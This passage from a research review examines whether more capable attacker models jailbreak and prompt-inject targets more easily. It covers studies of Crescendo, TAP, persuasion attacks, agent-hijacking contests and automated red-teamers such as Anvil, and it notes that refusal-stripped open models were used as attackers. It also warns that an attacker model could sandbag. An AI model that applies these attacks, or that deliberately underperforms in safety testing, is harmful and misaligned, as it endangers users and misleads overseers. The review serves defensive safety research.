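Across two sets of goals, this gives 48 comparisons between the small and large attacker. As expected, the large one usually did better, winning 30, but the small one won 15 and three were ties. Nine of the small attacker's wins came with Crescendo, including one against each of the six targets on HarmBench.

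That last result is odd, because Panfilov and colleagues attributed Crescendo's original success to its strong GPT-4 attacker. Both models still had their safety training, and the larger one may have refused more often to steer a conversation toward harm. The differences are also small. On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded on 2% to 7% of goals with the large model and 3% to 12% with the small one.

The new method mattered much more than the attacker's size. On HarmBench, Mistral Small with the notes broke more goals than Mistral Large did with any of the older methods, against all six targets. Against GPT-4o, Mistral Small broke 37% of goals and Mistral Large at most 16%. On the much smaller set of goals from the Crescendo paper, Mistral Small with the notes did better than Mistral Large against three targets, tied on one and did worse on two.

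Novikova and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using the larger attacker:

| Version | Goals broken |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51% |
| Deletes failed turns, gets the judge's explanation of each instead of notes | 48% |
| Deletes failed turns and forgets them | 36% |
| Keeps notes, never deletes a turn | 36% |

Neither half works well without the other. They conclude that the information an attacker has matters more than its capacity, and their results support this for two models of the same make and date. Nobody tested whether a weak attacker with good notes would do better than a frontier attacker without them, so the conclusion may not extend that far. This is another case of a better method shifting the curve sideways, as Panfilov and colleagues found when they compared PAIR, TAP and the others. The targets are from 2024, so the study provides little evidence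 about current models.

### Much weaker attackers against Anthropic's models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) tests small open models, with their refusals removed, as attackers against far more capable targets. Qwen3-32B attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When Franco added Fable 5.1 some months later, a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, had overtaken Qwen3-32B and replaced it as the attacker.

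Every target faced the same 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five judge models from five companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree. The confirmed success rates for the two methods that all three models faced were:

| Target | Attacker | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-32B | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Fable 5 | Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8% | 7.6% |

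The low rates fit the curve for attackers far behind their targets.

The same attacker did worse against Fable 5 than against the older Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the capability gap mattering, but under TAP the difference came mostly from Fable 5 returning more empty replies. Across both methods, Fable 5 answered 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, which is no real difference. It therefore isn't clear that a more capable model would be any better at recognizing a disguised request once it engaged. Under Persuasion, Fable 5 kept a large lead even among answered attempts, with attacks succeeding 0.7% of the time against it and 3.1% against Opus 4.8.

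The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is flawed because both the target and the attacker changed. If stronger attackers do better, some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness comes from facing a stronger attacker. Franco acknowledges this but gives reasons to think it can't be the whole explanation, including that success on child-safety requests under TAP nearly halved, which a stronger attacker would not cause.

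A rougher but more direct check compares changes in the log-odds of success. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the log-odds rose by 0.6 for TAP and 3.0 for PAP. In the DeepMind grid, replacing Gemini 3.6 Flash with 3.8 Flash as the attacker raised them by 0.2 to 0.5 against the three Flash targets. A newer attacker could therefore account for most of the TAP increase but little of the PAP increase, so Fable 5.1 seems easier to persuade than Fable 5. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but nobody has done so.

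### Targets vary more than attackers

Three of the recent experiments ran several attackers against several targets, counting the persuasive-essay test by Nogueira and colleagues. In all three, the choice of target made more difference than the choice of attacker:

| Experiment | Weakest to strongest attacker | Hardest to easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 13% to 90% | 3% to 90% |
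| Nogueira and colleagues | 12% to 41% | 11% to 51% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 150 queries | 58% to 77% | 3% to 96% |

The first row shows pooled rates and the others show averages, so the rows can't be compared with one another. The attackers' range in the first row also depends on Qwen3 235B, without which the weakest attacker is at 71%. All the ranges depend on which models the researchers picked. Still, Nogueira and colleagues describe the difference between attackers as larger than any difference between targets, while their own averages suggest the opposite.

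The gap formula gives attacker and target equal weight, so an extra point of log-odds on the exam should help an attacker as much as it helps a target. Recent evidence mostly supports this for attackers, as long as the model does not refuse to attack and the setup suits it, but the exam score predicts much less for targets.

Two open-weight models in the DeepMind study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, show most clearly that capability can help a model attack while giving it almost no protection as a target. Every attacker succeeded against them in more than 90% of scenarios. As attackers, they succeeded about 90% of the time against Gemini 3.6 Flash, matching Google's own Flash models. Against Argon, both succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

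## Which abilities make a model a good attacker?

Models with high exam scores are usually better attackers, but attacking a chatbot doesn't involve answering exam questions. Their success must come from some other ability that tends to accompany a high score. Panfilov and colleagues suspect persuasion, while Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect the skills that hackers use against software. Attacking may also need no special ability, in which case general capability helps as it does with most tasks that require planning and close reading.

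The answer matters to developers who want to know, before release, how dangerous a new model would be as an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues urge developers to measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. If an attacker's success depends mostly on other abilities, such tests could miss a dangerous model.

### What the exam's subjects suggest

Panfilov and colleagues checked which MMLU-Pro subjects best predict an attacker's success. Nearly all the correlations are positive. They are strongest for psychology, health and philosophy, and weaker for science and engineering.

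We would expect this pattern if attacking is a form of persuasion, which is plausible given the study's methods. PAP takes its techniques from social science, and Crescendo relies on steering a conversation. But a psychology exam tests textbook knowledge, and a model could define a persuasion technique correctly and still use it badly.

A bigger problem is that the 22 attackers' scores are correlated across subjects. A model that beats another at psychology usually beats it at physics too, and Ren and colleagues found the same pattern across separate benchmarks. Some subjects will therefore predict attack success better than others because they measure general capability more accurately, even if none of them contributes to that success.

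If a subject score and attack success are linked only through general capability, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with general capability. For example, if general capability correlates at 0.95 with attack success, 0.93 with psychology and 0.80 with engineering, then attack success will correlate at 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.88 with psychology and 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 with engineering. These numbers are invented, but science and engineering scores could well be the noisier measures of general capability, since some developers train their models heavily on mathematics, which raises science and engineering scores without raising much else.

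The sample is also small. With 22 attackers, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.94. The differences between subjects' correlations are less uncertain than this interval suggests, because every subject is scored on the same attackers. But many of the attackers belong to the same few families, so the sample is equivalent to fewer than 22 independent models. Separating the explanations would require attackers that are strong in one ability and weak in another, which is rare among ordinary open models.

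### Writing prompts, grading them and planning

In the 600-pair study, the attacker also graded the target's replies. A capable attacker might therefore succeed because it is better at recognising when a draft almost worked and choosing which draft to build on.

Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge barely changed an attacker's success over 25 attempts, so a strong attacker's advantage must come mostly from the prompts it writes.

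Feedback may still matter despite the test's result. The attacker also reads the target's replies itself, and a capable model may learn more from a refusal than a weak one does. Novikova and colleagues' attacker also did better when it saw the judge's explanation of each failure.

Planning may also make a model a better attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs to reason before it writes, but *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) found that the benefit depends on training. Instructing a model to think through a strategy first did not improve its attacks until the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that paired a strategy with a finished prompt, after which thinking first helped considerably. A general ability to reason may be of little use to an attacker that hasn't learned how to plan attacks.

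### Are more capable models more persuasive?

If persuasion explains the link between exam scores and attack success, more capable models should be more persuasive. Most of the evidence is about persuading people, and it only partly supports this.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models. They measured how far each model shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to this shift.

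That average combines two groups of models with different gains. Among open models to which the team had given the same conversational training, the gain was 1.8 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Among models whose developers had done their own training, it was 0.3 points, with an uncertainty range that easily includes zero. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably used the same amount of computing power differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the team estimates a hundredfold increase would add.

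Capability predicted attack success well among the attackers in the 600-pair study, which had all been treated the same way to remove their refusals. It was a much weaker predictor among the commercial and open models that attacked without this treatment.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In their second experiment, run in November 2025, a conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 raised it by 15.6 points, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. They attribute the models' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability.

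The ranking suggests that the developer matters at least as much. Anthropic's model had also come first in their August experiment, and Grok 4 had come last or close to it on both issues. Yet Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier.

Anthropic's models also came first and xAI's last when Nogueira and colleagues had models persuade each other to write false essays. This is weak evidence that the same skill works on both people and models. But Grok often got stuck refusing in that test, whereas the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments almost never declined to argue their side. In Hagendorff and colleagues' jailbreak study, Grok 3 Mini extracted more harmful material than any other attacker, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The studies used different model versions,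 so these comparisons are only suggestive.

Reviews of earlier work are also inconclusive. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which larger models and reasoning models persuaded people better, though the benefit of size may level off. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistently significant effect of which model did the persuading, and attributes this to the small number of studies. With other factors held constant, models based on GPT-4 were more persuasive than Claude 3 models. Chen and colleagues found the reverse order in the next generation of models.

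### People and models may respond to different things

Even a reliable measure of how well a model persuades people might not predict how well it attacks other models, because the methods that work best on people may have little effect on models.

Of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the bare instruction. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the general advantage of facts. In their study, using facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

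*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional canvassers and champion debaters. The models were more persuasive, apparently because they could produce a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length.

An attacker's speed and volume should matter less against a target that reads instantly and has already learned most of the facts. The jailbreaks in the 600-pair study work mainly by disguising what the user wants, which is a different task from persuading someone about the minimum wage.

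Some persuasive wording does work on models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) asked three small reasoning models for help making regulated drugs, using matched pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they used a classic principle of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority. Across 126,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. In an earlier test with an easier request, they raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% on GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason before answering.

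*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) found that persuasive prompts raised attack success against every model it tested, but that the most effective persuasion principles differed between models. A good attacker may therefore need to work out which principles work best on a particular target.

*PsychJail* (2026) trained an attacker to do this, with up to five turns of conversation per goal. Its successful attacks usually worked on the first turn, and the average was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns across four targets. This is partly because the training gave higher rewards for early success. Still, the attacker's skill seems to lie in choosing a good opening, since it rarely needed a long conversation to succeed.

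### Nobody has tested persuasion scores directly

These studies show that persuasive wording works on models, but not that more persuasive models are better attackers. Meincke and colleagues wrote their own prompts, so their experiment had no attacking model, and *PsychJail* trained its attacker on attacks. No published study seems to have measured how persuasive different models are and checked whether the scores predict their success as attackers.

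One reason may be that no agreed score exists. Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

The models for such a test already exist. Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model, trained on human conversations, predicted would change the listener's mind most. This raised its effect on people from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without changing the underlying model. Researchers could remove the model's refusals and run it as an attacker with and without the selection step. If the version with selection succeeded on more attack goals, that would show that persuasion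 matters apart from general capability.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make small models significantly more persuasive. Comparing those models' attacks before and after the training would also help to separate the effect of persuasiveness from that of size.

### Skill at exploiting software

Kurakin and colleagues compared their attackers with an outside measure of a specific skill, exploiting software bugs. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) tests how far an AI agent can get in exploiting 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses, and scores the agent by the percentage of steps it reaches.

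The table sets those scores beside the attackers' success rates in the DeepMind prompt-injection test, with 150 queries per scenario:

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | Against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3 | 83% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 24.7 | 85% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 91% | 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4 | 97% | 13% |

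Kurakin and colleagues conclude that skill at prompt injection goes with skill in other areas of cybersecurity, and they recommend further study of the link. The order of the attackers against Gemini 3.6 Flash does match the order of their ExploitBench scores, apart from one swap between neighbours. Five attackers in random order would match that closely only about 4% of the time. (The team's main results put Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89% instead of 83%, which would raise the figure to about 7%.)

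Most of the agreement comes from Argon, which ranks first on everything and probably would on unrelated tests too, so its result says little about which abilities matter. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 is more informative, because GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher on ExploitBench but is no better at attacking. With about 100 scenarios, chance could hide a true lead for GLM-5.3 of perhaps seven points against Gemini 3.6 Flash, but there is no sign of one.

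The two targets also make it hard to tell most attackers apart, because nearly every attacker succeeds against Gemini 3.6 Flash and almost none succeed against Argon. Gemini 3.7 Flash would have been a better target, since Argon, as an attacker, did far better against it than the weaker attackers did.

Exploiting software and attacking a model in this test are both long searches in which an agent uses tools and learns from partial progress. The DeepMind scoring gave an attacker 0.4 of a point for getting the target to call the right tool, and the rest for correct inputs. An agent that is good at building on partial progress should do well at both tasks. A short conversational attack such as PAP would offer little to build on, so skill at phrasing requests might matter more. The ability that matters may therefore depend on the kind of attack, though nobody has compared persuasion and security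 skill on the same attackers.

### What the strongest attacker did differently

Kurakin and colleagues also examined records of the attacks to see what set Argon apart. Once its agents had tried the ready-made strategies, they checked the shared list of best results more often and converged sooner on promising approaches. They were also better at making the planted request look like a natural part of the user's task and at rewording it so that it did not look suspicious to the target.

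Pooling results involves managing a search, which fits the comparison with software exploitation. Disguising a request and avoiding suspicion are closer to persuasion, because they depend on anticipating how another model will read a text. Qwen3 235B failed to do this when it kept telling its targets what it planned to do.

These are observations of one very capable model, with no counts of how often each behaviour occurred, and Argon differs from the weaker attackers in many ways. The team's experiment with the strategy library gives firmer evidence about one of Argon's strengths, finding approaches that Gemini 3.8 Flash could use but did not discover.

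## What the curve predicts for human testers, and what has happened so far

If success depends on the capability gap, even skilled human red-teamers should do steadily worse against each new generation of models, because models become more capable every few months and people don't. Panfilov and colleagues forecast this decline by treating a human tester as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and using their fitted curve to predict that person's success against current and future targets. The predicted success falls as targets approach that score and keeps falling after they pass it.

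The curve is a median over all the study's targets except the four early Llama models. The team chose a median because nobody knows whether future developers will train their models as cautiously as Meta trained Llama 3 or as loosely as Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. If new models resist attacks as well as the early Llamas did, human testers should lose their effectiveness sooner than the curve predicts.

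### An ambiguous parameter

The median curve's published parameters are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. In the study's formula, b is the intercept, which would put a human's success rate against an equally capable target at 31%. But −0.79 could instead be the gap at which the attacker succeeds half the time. The formula would then be k × (gap + 0.79), and the success rate at equal capability would be 80%.

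The study's separate fits for each target strongly favour the 50% reading. Across the 23 targets left after the exclusions, the median intercept is +1.23, and only Llama 3.2 1B has an intercept below −0.79. The median gap at which success reaches 50%, calculated as −b/k, is −0.74, close to the published −0.79. The fits don't match the forecast exactly, since their median slope is 1.45 instead of 1.73, probably because they date from the study's first version. The attack methods added since then can't explain an intercept two units lower, because they can only raise a pair's best result.

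Panfilov and colleagues also describe an attacker as highly effective when it matches its target, which fits a success rate of 80% much better than 31%. So −0.79 is very probably the capability gap at which attacks succeed 50% of the time, though the team's public code should settle the question.

The table shows what each reading predicts for the human tester, in new calculations from the published parameters:

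| Target's exam score | If −0.79 is the intercept | If −0.79 is the 50% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 6% |

If −0.79 is the curve's intercept, predicted success falls below 10% once targets score about 0.95. If it is the capability gap at which attacks succeed half the time, that doesn't happen until targets score about 0.986. The forecast could therefore mean that human testers are already nearly useless against the best models or that they still succeed on half of the goals.

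### The human's exam score

Panfilov and colleagues call the 0.898 an assumption and give no source. It almost certainly comes from the original MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro is based, where 89.8% is the usual estimate of expert accuracy. MMLU-Pro is harder, with up to ten answer choices per question instead of four and fewer easy questions, so the same experts would probably score lower. The estimate is also for specialists answering questions in their own fields, and no single tester knows law, chemistry and history that well.

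If experts would really score 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, their predicted success rate against a target scoring 0.95 drops to 3% under the intercept reading and 21% under the 50% reading.

Even a correct exam score might be a poor measure of a person's skill at attacking. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, the best performer in the first public contest run by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking them. It would be better to find the model that attacks about as well as a person does and use its exam score to place that person on the scale. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable model attackers matched experienced human red-teamers. That would put those red-teamers level with a good model of early 2025, probably somewhat below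 0.898.

### An exam near its ceiling

Frontier models seem to have already reached the human mark on MMLU-Pro. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the exams on which leading models exceed 90%. The forecast therefore now depends on the last few points of the exam, where the score is least informative.

The step from 0.98 to 0.99 is 0.70 on the log-odds scale, almost as large as the step from 0.898 to 0.95, so mistakes in the answer key matter a great deal at scores that high. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. A perfect model would then score about 0.97, and the predicted success of human testers would stop falling at about 5% on the intercept reading or 29% on the 50% reading, however capable later models became.

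The forecast also depends on the choice of log-odds. Panfilov and colleagues tried several alternatives and found that the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted slightly better. They kept log-odds because they expected it to distinguish better between future models that score near the top of the exam.

With the ratio, a perfect score is only 0.11 above the human's. The team didn't publish a slope for that version, but a slope of about 3 would match the log-odds slope for models scoring around 0.4. Human success would then fall from 80% at equal capability to about 74% against a target that answers every question correctly. The two definitions fit the data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts, and results from attackers that score 0.62 or less can't show which is right.

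A harder exam would give top scores room to rise again, but someone would have to refit the curve to the new scores and work out how human testers would do on the exam.

### People learn, cooperate and use AI

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast doesn't account for people learning as they go. Someone who finds a trick on one goal will try it on the next, which the study's attackers could not do. The automated method AutoDAN-Turbo tries to copy this ability, but the team notes that TAP did better in a direct comparison. That result may reflect AutoDAN-Turbo itself more than the value of learning. Kurakin and colleagues got a large improvement from Gemini 4 Argon by letting it reuse strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios.

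Human testers can also work in teams for weeks, make far more than 25 attempts, and use AI models to write their prompts. When a person directs a group of AI agents, their combined ability rises with each new model, so the attacker's ability is no longer fixed. The forecast is most plausible for a person typing prompts alone with a small budget.

### The public contest

The largest body of evidence on human attackers comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest held in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues report the results. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

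In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through a task for a user, such as sorting email or fixing code. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and had to use it to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack, so the user wouldn't notice. Participants saw the conversation up to that point but not the name of the model. A real attacker usually wouldn't see the conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this type.

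The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. This per-attempt rate is much lower than the share of goals that people eventually broke. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least resistant, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios.

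Opus 4.5 faced about 320 attempts per scenario. If every scenario had been equally hard and received the same effort, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would have broken about 80% of them. The actual share was 35%, which suggests that some scenarios were far harder than others, as with the repeated runs of Crescendo.

As the contest went on, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. For several models it jumped partway through, which Dziemian and colleagues link to participants finding reusable strategies. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and a single participant contributed every attack based on it. The forecast leaves out this kind of learning across goals.

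If capability protected targets against human attackers of fixed skill, people's success rates should have fallen steadily as the targets became more capable. The correlation between the models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, and people's success rates was only −0.31, which chance could easily produce with 13 models (p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, success rates did fall as capability rose, from 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

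Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 differ by 2.9 in log-odds. To gain that much on the jailbreak curve, an attacker would need to raise its exam score from 0.62, the best in the 600-pair study, to 0.898, the score assumed for the human. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85% on GPQA, so it was not a weak model. These were prompt injections, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may make their exam scores a worse guide than usual. Even so, a difference this large is hard to explain by capability.

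### Do prompts that break weak models work on strong ones?

A human tester who can't break a strong model might practise on a weak one and reuse the prompts on the strong one. This would avoid the problem of the capability gap, because the tester would only need to be able to break the weak model.

Jailbreaks found on small open-weight models have transferred directly to frontier systems at least once. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, discussed such jailbreaks in *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, an interview CyberScoop published on September 24, 2026. He was probably referring to GCG, which he helped create in 2023. GCG's prompts come from an algorithm, so they are poor evidence about prompts that people write.

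Dziemian and colleagues tested whether human-written attacks transfer between models by replaying 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against all 13 models and two others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple tricks are enough to break a weak target, while an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits something that models have in common.

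Practising on weak models therefore looks like a poor way to break the strongest ones, at least when the attacker reuses a prompt unchanged. But contest participants wrote their prompts for the specific model they were attacking. Someone who tested each draft on many weak models and kept only the prompts that worked on all of them might do better.

The replayed attacks also worked less often on newer models, succeeding 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and they describe human red-teaming in the contest as close to saturation. This is the best evidence that the forecast is coming true, and the trend is in the direction of the prediction in *AI 2027* that AI systems will eventually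 become impossible to jailbreak.

A falling transfer rate need not mean that more capable models are harder for people to fool. Replaying old prompts shows whether old attacks still work, but people facing a new model would adapt. Gray Swan also gives each company the attacks that worked on its own models and on open-weight models, for robustness research, and the company can train against them. Kurakin and colleagues' own agents often broke these Gemini models, so the models still had weaknesses to find.

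### People against 2026 models

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In October, Gray Swan relaunched the platform with a larger challenge. Kahn reports that it offered $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Participants attacked agents in the kind of software that companies deploy, with new scenarios each week until November 2.

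Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, people often broke Chinese open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but people usually broke them within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. If so, human testing is getting harder partly because the task has changed, which an exam score can't measure.

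Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that get past its biosecurity classifiers, which block dangerous requests about biology. In one such bounty, testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on eight test questions. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that they found a severe jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three others. Progress was slow, but human red-teaming is still far from over, since testers had at least partial success on half the questions.

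SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its release in June 2026. Anthropic disputes the claim. Pliny described using several AI agents together, so even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of what a person can do unaided.

Government testers have deeper access to models than outsiders do. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describes work on models from 2025, this access helped the American and British institutes find more sophisticated weaknesses. They could test prototype safeguards before launch and compare versions of the same model with different levels of protection. This access doesn't change the capability gap, so the curve would not reflect its effect.

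### Anvil

In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, a system built on Claude that searches for jailbreaks by itself. 凤凰网 gives its results in three areas:

- **Biosecurity:** Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 test set-ups and tied with them in the other.
- **Cybersecurity:** It got past the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
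- **Information security:** It found its first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning after 435 requests. Human experts had needed about 102,200.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) had reported the biosecurity result in October. It also reported that the system needed at most 48 hours and that Anthropic had brought forward a goal set for January 2027.

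The last comparison is a ratio of 235 times fewer requests, but it is based on one first success on each side, and the number of requests needed for a first success varies a lot by chance. If each request had a fixed chance of working, a measured ratio of 235 would be consistent with a true ratio between about 6 and 9,000. The biosecurity result is stronger evidence because it covers 24 set-ups.

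Anvil's results fit the idea that people are falling behind the best automated attackers, as OpenAI found when it compared GPT-Red with human contestants. But Anvil's results don't test the curve. If a leading Claude model scores a little over 0.9 on the exam, the curve puts it barely ahead of the human expert, which would not predict a lead in 23 of 24 set-ups. Speed, persistence and a good search procedure probably explain more of that lead than the capability gap does. Many of the safeguards were also filters outside the model, which the 600-pair study tried to exclude.

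### Stronger open models and systems already in use

The curve also predicts that each stronger open model raises the risk to systems already in use, and the size of the increase follows from the slope alone. If the best open attacker's exam score rises from 0.62 to 0.80, its log-odds rise by 0.90, and a slope of 1.73 turns that into an increase of 1.55 in the log-odds of success. Against a system where the old attacker succeeded on 5% of goals, the new one would succeed on about 20%, and where the old one succeeded on 20%, the new one would succeed on about 54%. This forecast is more trustworthy than the one for human testers because it relies on the best-supported part of the study, the comparison of different attackers on the same target. It also doesn't depend on the target's exam score or the disputed −0.79, since neither changes when only the attacker improves. However, attackers' scores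 will eventually hit the exam's ceiling too.

Open models such as Kimi K3 already rival Google's Flash models as attackers. Researchers interviewed for the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* in October 2026 said that China's adoption of open-weight models was narrowing its capability gap with the United States. A developer can't withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its refusals, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the open models they used.

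Poor defences in open models create a separate risk. A company that builds an agent on a model as easy to hijack as Kimi K3 takes on that weakness whether or not attackers improve. The two risks don't necessarily grow together, since a developer could release a model that is good at attacking and hard to hijack.

### What developers do about it

A developer that finds a problem when retesting a deployed system can change the filters around the model instead of retraining it. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

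Anthropic also has Fable 5 pass sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to the less capable Opus 4.8. On the capability-gap account, Opus 4.8 should be easier to jailbreak, but it also has less dangerous knowledge to reveal. The curve predicts whether an attack succeeds, but not how much harm a success would do.

Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because some allow only a minor rule violation and others unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe the difference. A shared scale would also make comparisons like Anvil's easier to interpret, because Anvil's biosecurity result depends on how Anthropic judged severity.

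Automated attackers can also help repair the models they break. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system that designs better safeguards as well as finding jailbreaks. Skye and Eam tried a small version of the idea, giving GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours to restore the safety of a Google Gemma 4 model whose refusals had been removed. On test questions not used for tuning, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgments to one, compared with 26 for Google's official version. The repaired model also refused more harmless requests, 25 of 348 judgments compared with 8 for the official version, which exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set. They tested it with fixed questions rather than an adaptive attacker, so the result shows that refusals are easy to restore, but not whether they would withstand something like Anvil.

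Panfilov and colleagues expect automated red-teaming to become the main way to test models as people fall behind. They warn that this adds urgency to the problems of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and of overseeing models that are more capable than their overseers. If an attacker model held back, a vulnerable target would look safe, and human testers who could no longer break the target themselves would have little chance of noticing.
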